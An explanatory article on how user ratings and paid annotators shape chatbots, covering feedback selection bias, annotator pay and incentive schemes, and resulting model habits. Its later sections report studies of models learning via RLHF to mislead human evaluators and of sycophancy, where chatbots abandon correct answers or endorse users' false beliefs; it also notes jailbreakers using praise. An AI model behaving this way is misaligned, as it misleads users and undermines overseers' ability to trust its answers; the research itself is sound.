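When Cooper and Zafiroglu did their study, OpenAI had published no figures on how many ChatGPT users rate replies. For comparison, *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's own developers use. The 372 developers in the sample had each made more than ten requests. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 exchanges, or 0.6%, and clicked a thumb in 2% of conversations. The researchers put this down to people having little reason to interrupt their work. ChatGPT's users are much more varied, so their rate could be quite different.

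Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of these, 76% had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, 63% had rated a second attempt and 29% had written a comment. The researchers recruited many respondents specifically because they had given feedback, so these figures don't show how common feedback was among all users. The survey is more informative about differences between users. Daily users were more likely to have clicked a thumb, and people who had worked with AI or data science tools before were more likely to have written a comment. Among 78 respondents who had used none of the three methods, about a third had not known they could.

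The comments also covered less than OpenAI had hoped for at launch. People mostly wrote to help develop AI, to comment on their own use of ChatGPT, or to report faults. Concern about social or ethical problems was the least common motive listed.

*Feedback by Design* (2026) identifies four barriers to giving feedback: users and the model may lack a shared understanding of the task, and users may struggle to check a reply, to express what is wrong, or to give enough detail. In a controlled comparison, a chatbot designed to reduce these barriers received more feedback than ChatGPT, and the feedback was more relevant and specific.

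### How a wrong answer can win the vote

A low response rate would matter less if the people who voted were typical. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, argue that they are not, because people vote when a reply delights them or, far more often, when something has gone wrong. Suppose a fraction q of users are satisfied with a reply. Satisfied users click thumbs-up with probability u, and dissatisfied users click thumbs-down with probability d. On average,

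thumbs-up / thumbs-down = q / (1 − q) × u / d

The first factor is the ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users. The second depends only on how readily each group votes.

Take an invented example. People with colds ask ChatGPT whether antibiotics will cure them. One reply correctly tells them no, because viruses cause colds. Another promises that a short course will clear it up, which is wrong but welcome. A thousand users see each reply:

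| | Correct reply | Pleasant wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 700 | 600 |
| Share of them who click thumbs-up | 1% | 3% |
| Thumbs-up | 7 | 18 |
| Dissatisfied users | 300 | 400 |
| Share of them who click thumbs-down | 5% | 2% |
| Thumbs-down | 15 | 8 |
| Thumbs-up as a share of all votes | 32% | 69% |

The correct reply satisfied more people than the wrong one, but most of them didn't vote. Those who had hoped for a quick cure were annoyed enough to vote against it. The wrong reply delighted some readers, who voted for it, while most of the sceptics left without voting.

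The order would not reverse merely because dissatisfied users are more likely to vote. If the wrong reply had had the same voting rates as the correct one, it would have received 6 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, or 23% thumbs-up, and the correct reply would have stayed ahead. The order reverses because u/d is 1/5 for the correct reply and 3/2 for the wrong one. OpenAI could not fix this by giving every thumbs-down the same smaller weight.

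A company can't detect this problem from the votes alone. Seven thumbs-up and 15 thumbs-down could also come from 350 satisfied users voting at a rate of 2% and 650 dissatisfied users voting at 2.3%. Morandi and Viswanathan tested ways to correct for this in a simulation, using scores from GPT-4 as a substitute for true quality. The plain share of positive votes was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models were wrong by 22 to 33 points without good prior information about voting rates, and by 4 to 13 points with it. The researchers suggest getting this information from the flow of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. But that flow depends on satisfaction as well as voting rates, so a company may need to survey users who didn't vote.

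Even a perfect correction would show only how satisfied users were, and users can be satisfied with an inaccurate reply. If 800 users had believed the promise about antibiotics, the wrong reply would have won even with every user voting.

Ratings of Anthropic's Claude suggest that users can also approve of responses that don't serve their longer-term interests. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to find conversations that might distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgments and personal decisions. In some, Claude endorsed users' stories of persecution. Among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. The study measured the potential for harm, mostly without data on what happened afterwards, and its ratings came only from users who chose to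 give feedback. Even so, a company that trained on those ratings would have rewarded some conversations that carried these risks.

### Feedback written into the chat

Users also react in their next message by thanking the chatbot, telling it that it is wrong, or rephrasing their request. Outside researchers can study these reactions in two public collections of chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people try out and compare models. WildChat comes from people who received free access to OpenAI's GPT models in return for sharing their conversations.

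Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 223 Chatbot Arena conversations and found 101 pieces of feedback. Users rephrased a request 37 times, pointed out an error 31 times, asked for clarification 24 times and gave praise 9 times. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, applied the same categories to every user message after the first in 109 conversations from the two collections, and found feedback in more than half of those messages. *WildFeedback* (2024) used GPT-4 to look for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction across WildChat.

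| Study | Chats | How common feedback was | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | 223 from Chatbot Arena | In 77 chats, about a third | 92 negative, 9 positive |
| *WildFeedback* | 148,715 from WildChat | In 12.8% of chats | 13,582 dissatisfied chats, 5,447 satisfied |
| Liu and colleagues | 34 from WildChat | In 30 of 34 second messages | Praise rare |
| Nam and colleagues | About 6,300 at Google | In about 8% of messages | About 7% negative, 1% positive |

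The two WildChat studies differ so much mainly because they counted different things. Liu and colleagues treated a request such as adding a label to a chart as negative feedback, since the first reply had not fully met the user's needs. A search for open dissatisfaction would miss many such messages. Their sample was also small, at 34 chats. For Chatbot Arena, Liu and colleagues reused conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, so their high rate there is not typical of the site.

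Negative feedback outnumbered praise in all four studies, but that doesn't mean most replies were bad. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that correcting a chatbot can get the user a better answer, whereas thanking it brings little practical benefit. Someone who gets what they need from the first reply may also never send a second message, in which case these methods record nothing.

Liu and colleagues found that prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In the examples they read, users praised the model for going along with inappropriate requests. Some of these users were jailbreaking, meaning they were trying to talk the model out of its safety training, and used praise to encourage it. Treating all praise as a sign of a good reply would therefore reward the model for giving in. The pattern varied by site. Prompts that led to praise were of the lowest quality on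 Chatbot Arena but the highest in WildChat, where people more often brought real tasks.

Finding the feedback automatically introduces more errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model that found 58 of the 101 cases they had identified by hand and produced 76 false positives. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini with a better prompt. It found 36% of the feedback in their fully labelled conversations, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback.

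Some genuine complaints also apply only to the person who made them. A user might ask for a pasta recipe and then object that it isn't vegan. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a model classified only 47.9% of the negative feedback as feedback that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. A person checked 165 of these classifications and agreed with 86%.

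Researchers disagree about how useful the remaining feedback is. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to Chatbot Arena prompts, with and without the user's complaint. A reward model scored the version written with the complaint higher only 48% of the time, even when it was shown the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute such results to the automated judges. When they gave complaints from real chats to a large model, the share of problems it fixed rose from 70% to 89%. For a small model, the share rose from 26% to 53%. Yet when only the reply written with the complaint had fixed the problem, an AI judge chose that reply just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

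The researchers used another AI model to classify problems as fixed or not, and on real chats it agreed with human checkers only slightly better than chance. Their stronger evidence comes from errors they planted, where that model and the human checkers agreed closely. On these planted errors, the judge picked the large model's corrected reply over its uncorrected one only 55% of the time.

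## Annotators' pay, checks and incentives, 2019 to 2026

Data companies track how fast annotators work and how often their answers match someone else's, and they remove people who do badly. An annotator's choice between two replies can therefore affect their income the following week. Choosing the better reply usually protects that income, but not always.

### What a careful answer costs

Payment per task rewards speed. If a comparison pays $3, an annotator who spends 12 minutes on it earns $15 an hour, and one who spends 4 minutes earns $45. Hourly pay removes that incentive, but a limit on paid time per task can bring it back. Suppose a company pays $30 an hour for up to 20 minutes per task. An annotator who spends 40 minutes on a hard comparison to check the facts earns $10, which is half the hourly rate.

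Scale AI, which supplied annotators for OpenAI's early experiments, was sued over how it paid workers. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), the company allegedly offered $25 to $40 an hour, then used an algorithm to reduce or refuse payment when work ran over time. *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, an account of the case by the law firm King & Siegel, adds that the software allegedly took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, and that Scale AI moved people to lower-paid projects without notice. Scale AI disputed the claims.

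Slow workers can also lose a task. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes timers that returned unfinished tasks to a shared pool, where someone else could claim them. Pay for the same work could change from day to day. Former Scale AI employees said it depended on how many annotators were available and how quickly the client needed the data.

Some companies don't pay annotators for the time they spend learning the instructions. One annotator in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* earned $15 an hour for 36 hours of work but nothing for 12 hours of training, an average of $11.25 an hour. When training is unpaid, annotators who spend longer studying the guidelines earn less per hour overall.

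The heaviest penalty is removal from a project. A screenwriter named Fowler, whose account Longreads quotes, found and lost work on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor, which recruits professionals to train AI, replied that it tries to give "as much notice as possible when these projects change". Workers often don't know what keeps them on a project. Josh Dzieza's 2026 feature in The Verge, which Longreads also quotes, describes each platform as having its own "mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". Workers who don't know how they are measured have good reason to work quickly and avoid unusual answers.

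These accounts cover the industry in general, and most don't name the client. They show which pressures annotators face, but not how strong those pressures were on any particular OpenAI project.

### Why agreement rewards guessing

No one can look up the right answer to most comparisons, so companies often check annotators against other people. A reviewer may redo the task, or several annotators may answer it independently. Suppose an annotator earns a bonus b whenever the reviewer makes the same choice, and thinks the reviewer will choose reply A with probability p. On average,

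choosing A earns p × b, and choosing B earns (1 − p) × b

Choosing A pays more whenever p is above one half. The annotator's own opinion appears in neither expression, and affects the outcome only by helping the annotator predict what the reviewer will think.

An annotator might have to compare two replies to a tax question. Reply A correctly says in two lines that an expense doesn't qualify, while Reply B explains at length, with tidy headings, how to claim it. The annotator spends 15 minutes confirming that A is right, but expects that choosing it will fail the check seven times in ten because a hurried reviewer will prefer B. A written explanation might persuade the reviewer, if the form has room for one and the reviewer reads it. Otherwise the annotator will probably lose the bonus despite the extra work, and will have less reason to look up the tax rules next time.

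If all of InstructGPT's annotators had simply picked the longer reply, they would have agreed almost every time instead of 73% of the time, and a company that looked only at agreement would have mistaken this for an improvement.

Checking agreement still helps catch annotators who click at random, because they match another person's choice only half the time. A company may even want annotators to predict the checker's choice, as OpenAI did in 2020 when it hired annotators to match its researchers' judgments of summaries. The check does harm when the reviewer knows less or is less careful than the annotator, or when the company wants to learn how people's tastes differ.

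### Scale AI's golden tasks, 2019

OpenAI's experiments with GPT-2 used annotators' answers in training almost at once, which left little time to get a second person's answer. Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019) explains that OpenAI needed about 5,000 judgments an hour, each within 30 minutes. Scale AI normally gave a task to several people and held back each batch until it knew more about their work, but for OpenAI it had to send every answer after only one person had done the task.

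It relied instead on golden tasks, whose answers it already knew. Its staff usually wrote these by hand, but that was too slow for a client who kept starting new experiments, and clear answers were hard to find. Scale AI therefore automated the process:

1. The system took a small sample of tasks from a new project and gave each one to several of the company's most trusted annotators.
2. If nearly all of them chose the same answer, the task became a golden task with that answer.
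3. Once there were enough golden tasks, Scale AI opened the project to its wider workforce.
4. The system hid golden tasks among the ordinary ones and stopped using answers from anyone who scored below a threshold.
5. When an annotator's quality seemed to dip, the system sent that person more golden tasks to find out quickly.

Annotators could exploit the first version. In the project on descriptive continuations, the right answer was very often the longest of the four, so someone who always picked the longest could pass the golden tasks and earn far more than someone who read all four. Scale AI noticed because an audit showed falling quality and people were spending less time on each task. It then added golden tasks in which the longest continuation was wrong, and gave them extra weight.

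Alerts also went off when agreement, speed or time per task moved outside the normal range. Staff audited annotators close to the threshold, in case the system was removing good workers or keeping bad ones. Every day, annotators repeated a small set of tasks that OpenAI's researchers had judged themselves.

The golden tasks could not show how people handled difficult cases, because tasks on which the trusted annotators disagreed were left out. Suppose half of a project's tasks have an obvious answer. An annotator who answers those properly and picks the longer text in the rest might score 95% on the golden tasks, the same as one who thinks about every task. Scale AI acknowledged that its golden tasks did not represent the whole project, but accepted this because it wanted to remove malicious and unqualified workers while leaving room for differences in taste.

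The golden tasks also could not reveal a mistake that the trusted annotators shared. If, in OpenAI's summarising tasks, they too favoured sentences copied from the source, the system would have recorded a copied summary as the right answer and marked down anyone who disagreed.

### The Kenyan workers and the toxicity filter

The best-known report on the pay behind ChatGPT covers workers who labelled harmful text rather than rated answers. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, described about three dozen people in Kenya who did this work for OpenAI from November 2021. Employed by Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco, they marked descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence so that OpenAI could train a detector for such material. OpenAI confirmed that it built the detector into ChatGPT, and that the work also helped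 it remove toxic text from training data.

These workers labelled text to train a separate program to recognise certain kinds of text, which affected what ChatGPT could show users. They did not rank ChatGPT's replies, so their labels did not affect which of two acceptable answers it would learn to give.

Perrigo found that Sama's workers on the OpenAI contract took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. Sama gave a higher range, $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and Sama said the fee also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. The most junior workers received a basic salary of about $170 a month and a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, plus commission for meeting targets such as accuracy and speed.

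Three employees said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes, although some passages ran to more than a thousand words. Sama said the number was 70, which would allow nearly eight minutes each. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had set no productivity targets, and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support.

All four employees Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama said workers could see licensed therapists individually or in groups at any time. The company cancelled its contracts with OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, after a separate project to collect images included illegal categories. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never intended to collect images of child sexual abuse.

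The documents also show that instructions can fail even on questions that seem to need only a simple label. One worker could not tell whether a story counted as sexual violence if a character's consent changed partway through. The worker asked OpenAI's researchers, but the document records no answer.

### From general annotators to specialists

Contractors in the United States, meanwhile, earned more for working on ChatGPT's replies, though their pay was not always high. Alexej Savreux of Kansas City, who had made sandwiches and hauled junk, helped train OpenAI's systems for $15 an hour and up, without benefits.

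As chatbots took on harder questions, companies began hiring people who could tell whether an answer about law or medicine was right. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor was recruiting from a wide range of professions. Sara Kubik, a lawyer who finds such work rewarding and takes it on when her practice is quiet, said that one of her Mercor projects was for OpenAI, according to The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026).

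Specialists' pay varies. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) gives a pay figure for Project Lily, in which contractors grade real ChatGPT conversations. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* covers job advertisements from October 2026. At the lower end, Ngo's *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (2025) reports that Mercor closed Musen, a large project that was not for OpenAI, in November 2025 and offered its workers places on another project at a lower rate.

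| Work | Pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling toxic text in Kenya for OpenAI, 2021–22 | $1.32 to $2 after tax; $1.46 to $3.74 according to Sama | Perrigo |
| Annotation in general, United States | $10 to $25 | Privacy International |
| Mercor's Musen project and its replacement, November 2025 | $21, then $16 | Ngo |
| Some assignments on Project Lily, 2026 | More than $50 | International Business Times |
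| Advertisements for civil rights lawyers, October 2026 | Up to $400 | EconoTimes |

The figures mix take-home pay, contract rates and advertised maximums, so they show a wide spread more reliably than a steady rise.

The more a project pays, the more an annotator loses by being removed from it. Expertise also creates a problem for agreement checks, because a lawyer's judgment is worth most when it differs from what other people would say, but a reviewer without legal training may see only a disagreement. Fowler, the screenwriter who lost seven projects, said recent graduates managed her work.

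### Disputes over employment

Most of the recent lawsuits are about whether annotators are really independent contractors. California law treats a worker as an employee unless the company proves three things: that it doesn't control how the person works, that the work lies outside its usual business, and that the person runs an independent business of the same kind. Employees are entitled to a minimum wage, overtime and breaks. Close supervision may improve annotators' judgments, but it also makes it harder for a company to prove that they are contractors.

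Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle the lawsuit over its time limits, without admitting liability, and a court gave preliminary approval. According to King & Siegel, the settlement covers people who worked as contributors while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the contributors were employees.

Other firms that have worked for OpenAI face similar claims. *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported a proposed class action against Surge AI, which names OpenAI and Meta among its clients. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reported that a lawsuit in Texas in May 2026 accused Mercor of wrongly treating more than 30,000 people as contractors to avoid payroll taxes and benefits. Mercor also faced at least seven class actions that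 spring after a data breach at another company, according to *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling* (Bindley, 2026).

The outcome could affect annotation quality as well as wages. If companies had to pay for training and for every hour worked, annotators would lose less pay by taking time to read the instructions and check facts.

### Annotators who use AI

Annotators can save time by asking a chatbot for the answer. In September 2026, Cox reported for the news site 404 Media that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for doing so. He saw internal documents and spoke to three contractors, two of whom said that companies had removed people for using AI. One called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity"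 of their work.

Two of the three worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it removes people once it confirms they have done so. OpenAI declined to comment, according to a Slashdot summary of Cox's report.

Some contractors review the work of others and are instructed to spot AI use without any software. They may not use detection tools, which the instructions describe as unreliable, or use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They look for signs such as repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and very fast work, and must judge the overall pattern. They must not tell the annotator what made them suspicious, since that would help people hide AI use. As a result, an honest worker who naturally writes in a repetitive style cannot find out what to change or easily challenge a mistake.

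Writing style also gives reviewers little evidence of chatbot use when an annotator only clicks to choose a reply. A contractor could paste two replies into a chatbot, copy its choice and wait a few minutes before submitting it. The reward model would then be trained on the chatbot's choices, labelled as human. If many annotators used the same chatbot, they would agree with one another more often and so score higher on agreement checks.

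Cox's contractors said the practice was common but gave no rate. Researchers have measured it only in simpler work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a program trained to recognise AI-written text. The sample was small, at 44 people.

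A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), estimated the rate of AI use at about 30% when workers had no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another. When researchers asked workers not to use AI, the summaries contained fewer essential keywords. Checking only for quality might therefore favour workers who used AI despite being asked not to.

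Neither study gives a rate for OpenAI's contractors. Writing a summary takes more effort than choosing a reply, so the temptation to use a chatbot is greater. A specialist earning $50 an hour also has more to lose than someone earning about a dollar per task. Chatbots have become much more capable since 2023.

### Choosing the worse reply on purpose

The contractor who told Cox about choosing replies at random or picking the worst one said it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse", but doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating replies too. Cox did not identify OpenAI as one of the companies this person had worked for.

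Arithmetic partly supports that doubt. Suppose 70% of honest annotators prefer reply A, and a share s of the workforce always chooses the opposite of what it honestly prefers. The share of votes for A becomes

0.7 × (1 − s) + 0.3 × s

| Saboteurs | Votes for A | Gap between the two rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.85 |
| 5% | 68% | 0.75 |
| 20% | 62% | 0.49 |

The last column is calculated with the Bradley–Terry formula. Sabotage narrows the gap, but reverses it only if more than half the workforce takes part. Random clicking lowers the vote share about half as much as deliberate reversal does.

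The calculation assumes that saboteurs are spread evenly across the work. If only four people judge answers about a rare disease, a single saboteur makes up a quarter of the workforce for that subject. Golden tasks would catch someone who always picks the worse reply, but not someone who answers the obvious tasks correctly and reverses the difficult ones.

### Paying for honest judgments

One remedy is to pay a bonus for good results on golden tasks. Suppose an annotator receives the bonus for answering at least 18 out of 20 correctly. Someone who works carefully and has a 95% chance of getting each task right earns the bonus 92% of the time, compared with 9% for someone who rushes and has a 75% chance on each. If careful work takes two extra hours and the annotator values an hour at $20, a bonus of about $48 makes the extra care worthwhile.

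That changes if the golden tasks are easy. If rushing still gives the right answer 90% of the time, the careless annotator earns the bonus 68% of the time, and the company would have to offer about $162. The bonus has no effect if annotators can recognise the golden tasks and work carefully only on those.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) analyses this kind of bonus for preference data. It assumes that the company can inspect only a limited number of answers and that annotators adjust their effort to the reward. The researchers concluded that golden tasks should have highly certain answers and look like ordinary tasks. In experiments with paid annotators, such tasks revealed careless work better than the usual attention checks, which tell annotators to pick a particular option. But because golden tasks need highly certain answers, no bonus depends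 on the difficult comparisons, as was also the case in 2019.

Another approach needs no known answers. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed paying two people for agreeing on a task they share, minus the amount they would agree by answering unrelated tasks. Applied to comparisons in which each reply is equally likely to appear on the left, the rule gives these results:

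| What both annotators do | Agreement on the same task | Agreement on unrelated tasks | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always click the left-hand reply | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Click at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Judge honestly, agreeing as often as InstructGPT's annotators | 73% | 50% | 0.23 |
| Always pick the longer reply | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The rule defeats the first two strategies. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that honest effort pays at least as well as any other strategy annotators might settle on, as long as they judge better than chance and can learn about a task only by doing it properly. Reply length breaks the second condition, because annotators can see which reply is longer without reading either.

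Experiments on such payments have had mixed results. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared a range of social and financial incentives on Mechanical Turk. Workers answered questions about a website more accurately when their pay depended on thinking about how others would respond, while most other incentives had weak effects. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), however, players paid this way in a repeated online game learned to coordinate on uninformative answers, while most players without such payments told the truth. Telling the truth took no extra effort in that game, whereas carefully comparing two long replies does.

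Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that payments based on other workers' answers cannot rule out this kind of coordination when people share an easily observed clue such as length. They found it simpler and more dependable to compare a random share of each person's answers with those of a trusted evaluator and pay a flat rate for the rest. The evaluator may make mistakes but must not be biased towards the same clue. For ChatGPT's annotators, this would mean having careful people redo a random sample of comparisons, including the ambiguous ones that Scale AI's golden tasks left out.

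## Since 2023: how annotators' tastes appear in model behaviour

Annotators tend to favour replies that are longer, more confident or more agreeable. The preference is usually slight, but training can turn it into a consistent pattern in a model's replies. OpenAI doesn't publish the comparisons used to train ChatGPT, so researchers have mostly looked for these preferences in other data and in models that anyone can download.

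### From a slight preference to a habit

Suppose two replies differ only in that one ends with a friendly offer of more help, and 55% of annotators prefer that one. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Under a drift penalty of weight β, the ideal model multiplies the starting odds of the friendly reply over the other by e^(reward gap / β), which is about 55 when β is 0.05. If the starting model produces both replies equally often, the ideal model adds the friendly ending 98% of the time, although 45% of annotators preferred the reply without it.

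| Annotators who prefer the feature | Reward gap | Replies with the feature, β = 0.1 | Replies with the feature, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.4% | 0.10 | 72% | 87% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 98% | More than 99.9% |

The multiplier applies to rare features too. With a multiplier of 55, a phrase that originally appeared in one reply in a thousand would end up in about one in twenty, often enough for regular users to notice.

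The calculation assumes that the two replies don't differ in any other way. Suppose agreeing with a mistaken user raises the reward by 0.2, but the resulting error lowers it by 0.3. The correction then has a reward 0.1 higher, and with β at 0.05 the ideal model is about 7 times as likely to give it. Reward models can also exaggerate a preference or fail to capture it. The formula therefore explains how a small preference can have a large effect, but it doesn't predict the size of the effect in a particular chatbot.

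### Length

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it partly blamed the chatbot's long-winded answers on annotators' preference for length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from RLHF comes from length alone. They trained small versions of Llama, Meta's downloadable model, on three sets of comparisons. Annotators had made the choices in only one set, from WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser.

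| Comparisons | What decided the better reply | Longer reply won | Average length before and after training | Reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Annotators' choices | 55.7% | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% |
| Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site | Users' upvotes | 59.6% | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% |
| RLCD | Software that requested one good and one bad reply | 63.1% | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% |

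A token is a word or part of one. For the last column, the researchers compared replies of similar length from before and after training. On the WebGPT data, replies of a given length scored hardly any better after training, and the reward rose because the model wrote longer replies.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded replies only for being close to a target length. On the WebGPT questions, AI judges preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained normally. The judges may have favoured longer replies, but they did not favour the longest of eight replies from the starting model, even though those were longer than the replies from the model trained for length. Training for length had apparently also made the replies more descriptive.

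Annotators' taste accounts for only part of this. They chose the longer WebGPT reply just 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores had a 0.72 correlation with length, where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer replies had no advantage, the correlation disappeared. But the reward model's accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, because it had learned little from the annotators except that longer replies tend to be preferred.

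Balancing worked better on the Stack Exchange data, where it led to shorter replies that the AI judges preferred. On the RLCD data, the reward model still scored longer replies higher after balancing. No person had judged the RLCD replies, so changing the annotators would not have removed that bias.

These experiments used models with seven billion parameters and 2023 training methods. They help explain why early chatbots gave long-winded answers, but they are weak evidence about the length of ChatGPT's answers in 2026.

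### Confidence and persuasion

Raters can notice a confident tone faster than they can check a fact. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers marked the errors in 900 texts, mostly written by AI models, and another group scored the texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered a text's score the most, much more than factual errors did.

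The researchers then had models write 1,500 more texts, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative or uncertain, or to use complex or simple language. The researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and missed more in the texts written to sound authoritative. They thought the texts written to sound uncertain contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers had found fewer.

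Ratings for confidence and quality had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that confidence caused the higher scores, since better answers may also sound more confident. The evidence that training passes the bias on to chatbots is weaker. At the same quality score, Meta's Llama 2 chatbot sounded more confident than Cohere's Command model. Meta used reinforcement learning and Cohere trained on people's scores by another method, but the models also differed in other ways. Hosking and colleagues called this evidence preliminary.

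Instructions can counteract annotators' tastes, as InstructGPT's hedging suggests. OpenAI told its annotators to reward openness about uncertainty, and without that instruction the same people might have produced a more confident chatbot.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes a more serious result of the same weakness, in which a model learns to persuade evaluators that wrong answers are right. To find the cause, the researchers replaced the usual imperfect reward with a perfect one, which the model earned only if its answer to a question was correct or, on programming tasks, if its program passed every test.

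The model gave more correct answers, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. The new reward did not encourage good explanations, so evaluators often found the explanations unconvincing and marked themselves unsure. The researchers concluded that the ordinary reward had taught the model to exploit evaluators' weaknesses. Reinforcement learning had fewer side effects when the reward was accurate, so the method alone did not cause them.

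Automatic checks now leave less room for persuasion in mathematics and programming, but they cannot judge most advice, or an essay.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five chatbots they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots reviewed a text more favourably when the user claimed to like it, and they often abandoned correct answers when the user expressed doubt. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions.

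The researchers tested whether annotators had rewarded this by taking 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data and having GPT-4 describe each pair of replies by 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. They then used a statistical model to predict from these features which reply the annotator had chosen. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Annotators also favoured truthful replies.

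In another test, crowdworkers saw 266 misconceptions, each with one reply that corrected the user and explained why, and another that argued persuasively for the mistake. The crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model for Claude 2, trained partly on human choices and partly on AI judgments, scored the persuasive reply higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, it scored the persuasive reply higher for 95% of all 266.

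Using this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes less often, but Claude 2 repeated them more often during its reinforcement learning. The model showed some sycophancy before reinforcement learning began.

Later work has looked more closely at when annotators reward agreement. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI grader assess both the user's claim and how far each reply went along with it. The grader matched the majority view of three researchers on 92% of test cases. The team, at Meta, applied it to three sets of human choices:

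| Comparisons | Who chose | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Preferred reply was less agreeable | Difference when the user made an invalid moral or personal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | Crowdworkers imagining they had written the request | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

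In the remaining comparisons, the two replies were equally agreeable. The overall preference for agreement was modest, and much of it came from cases where the user had a point. A model could still learn from those cases that agreement earns a reward, without learning that the user has to be right. The last column shows a more direct problem, which is that Chatbot Arena's visitors clearly favoured replies that went along with bad moral or personal claims. The Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly against such replies.

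The wording of a judge's instructions can also make inappropriate agreement more common. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had an AI judge either emphasise or play down each one while training a small Llama model. Emphasising them increased inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points compared with playing them down. Values picked at random sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it. Because the judge was a model, the experiment doesn't show how human annotators would have applied the same instructions.

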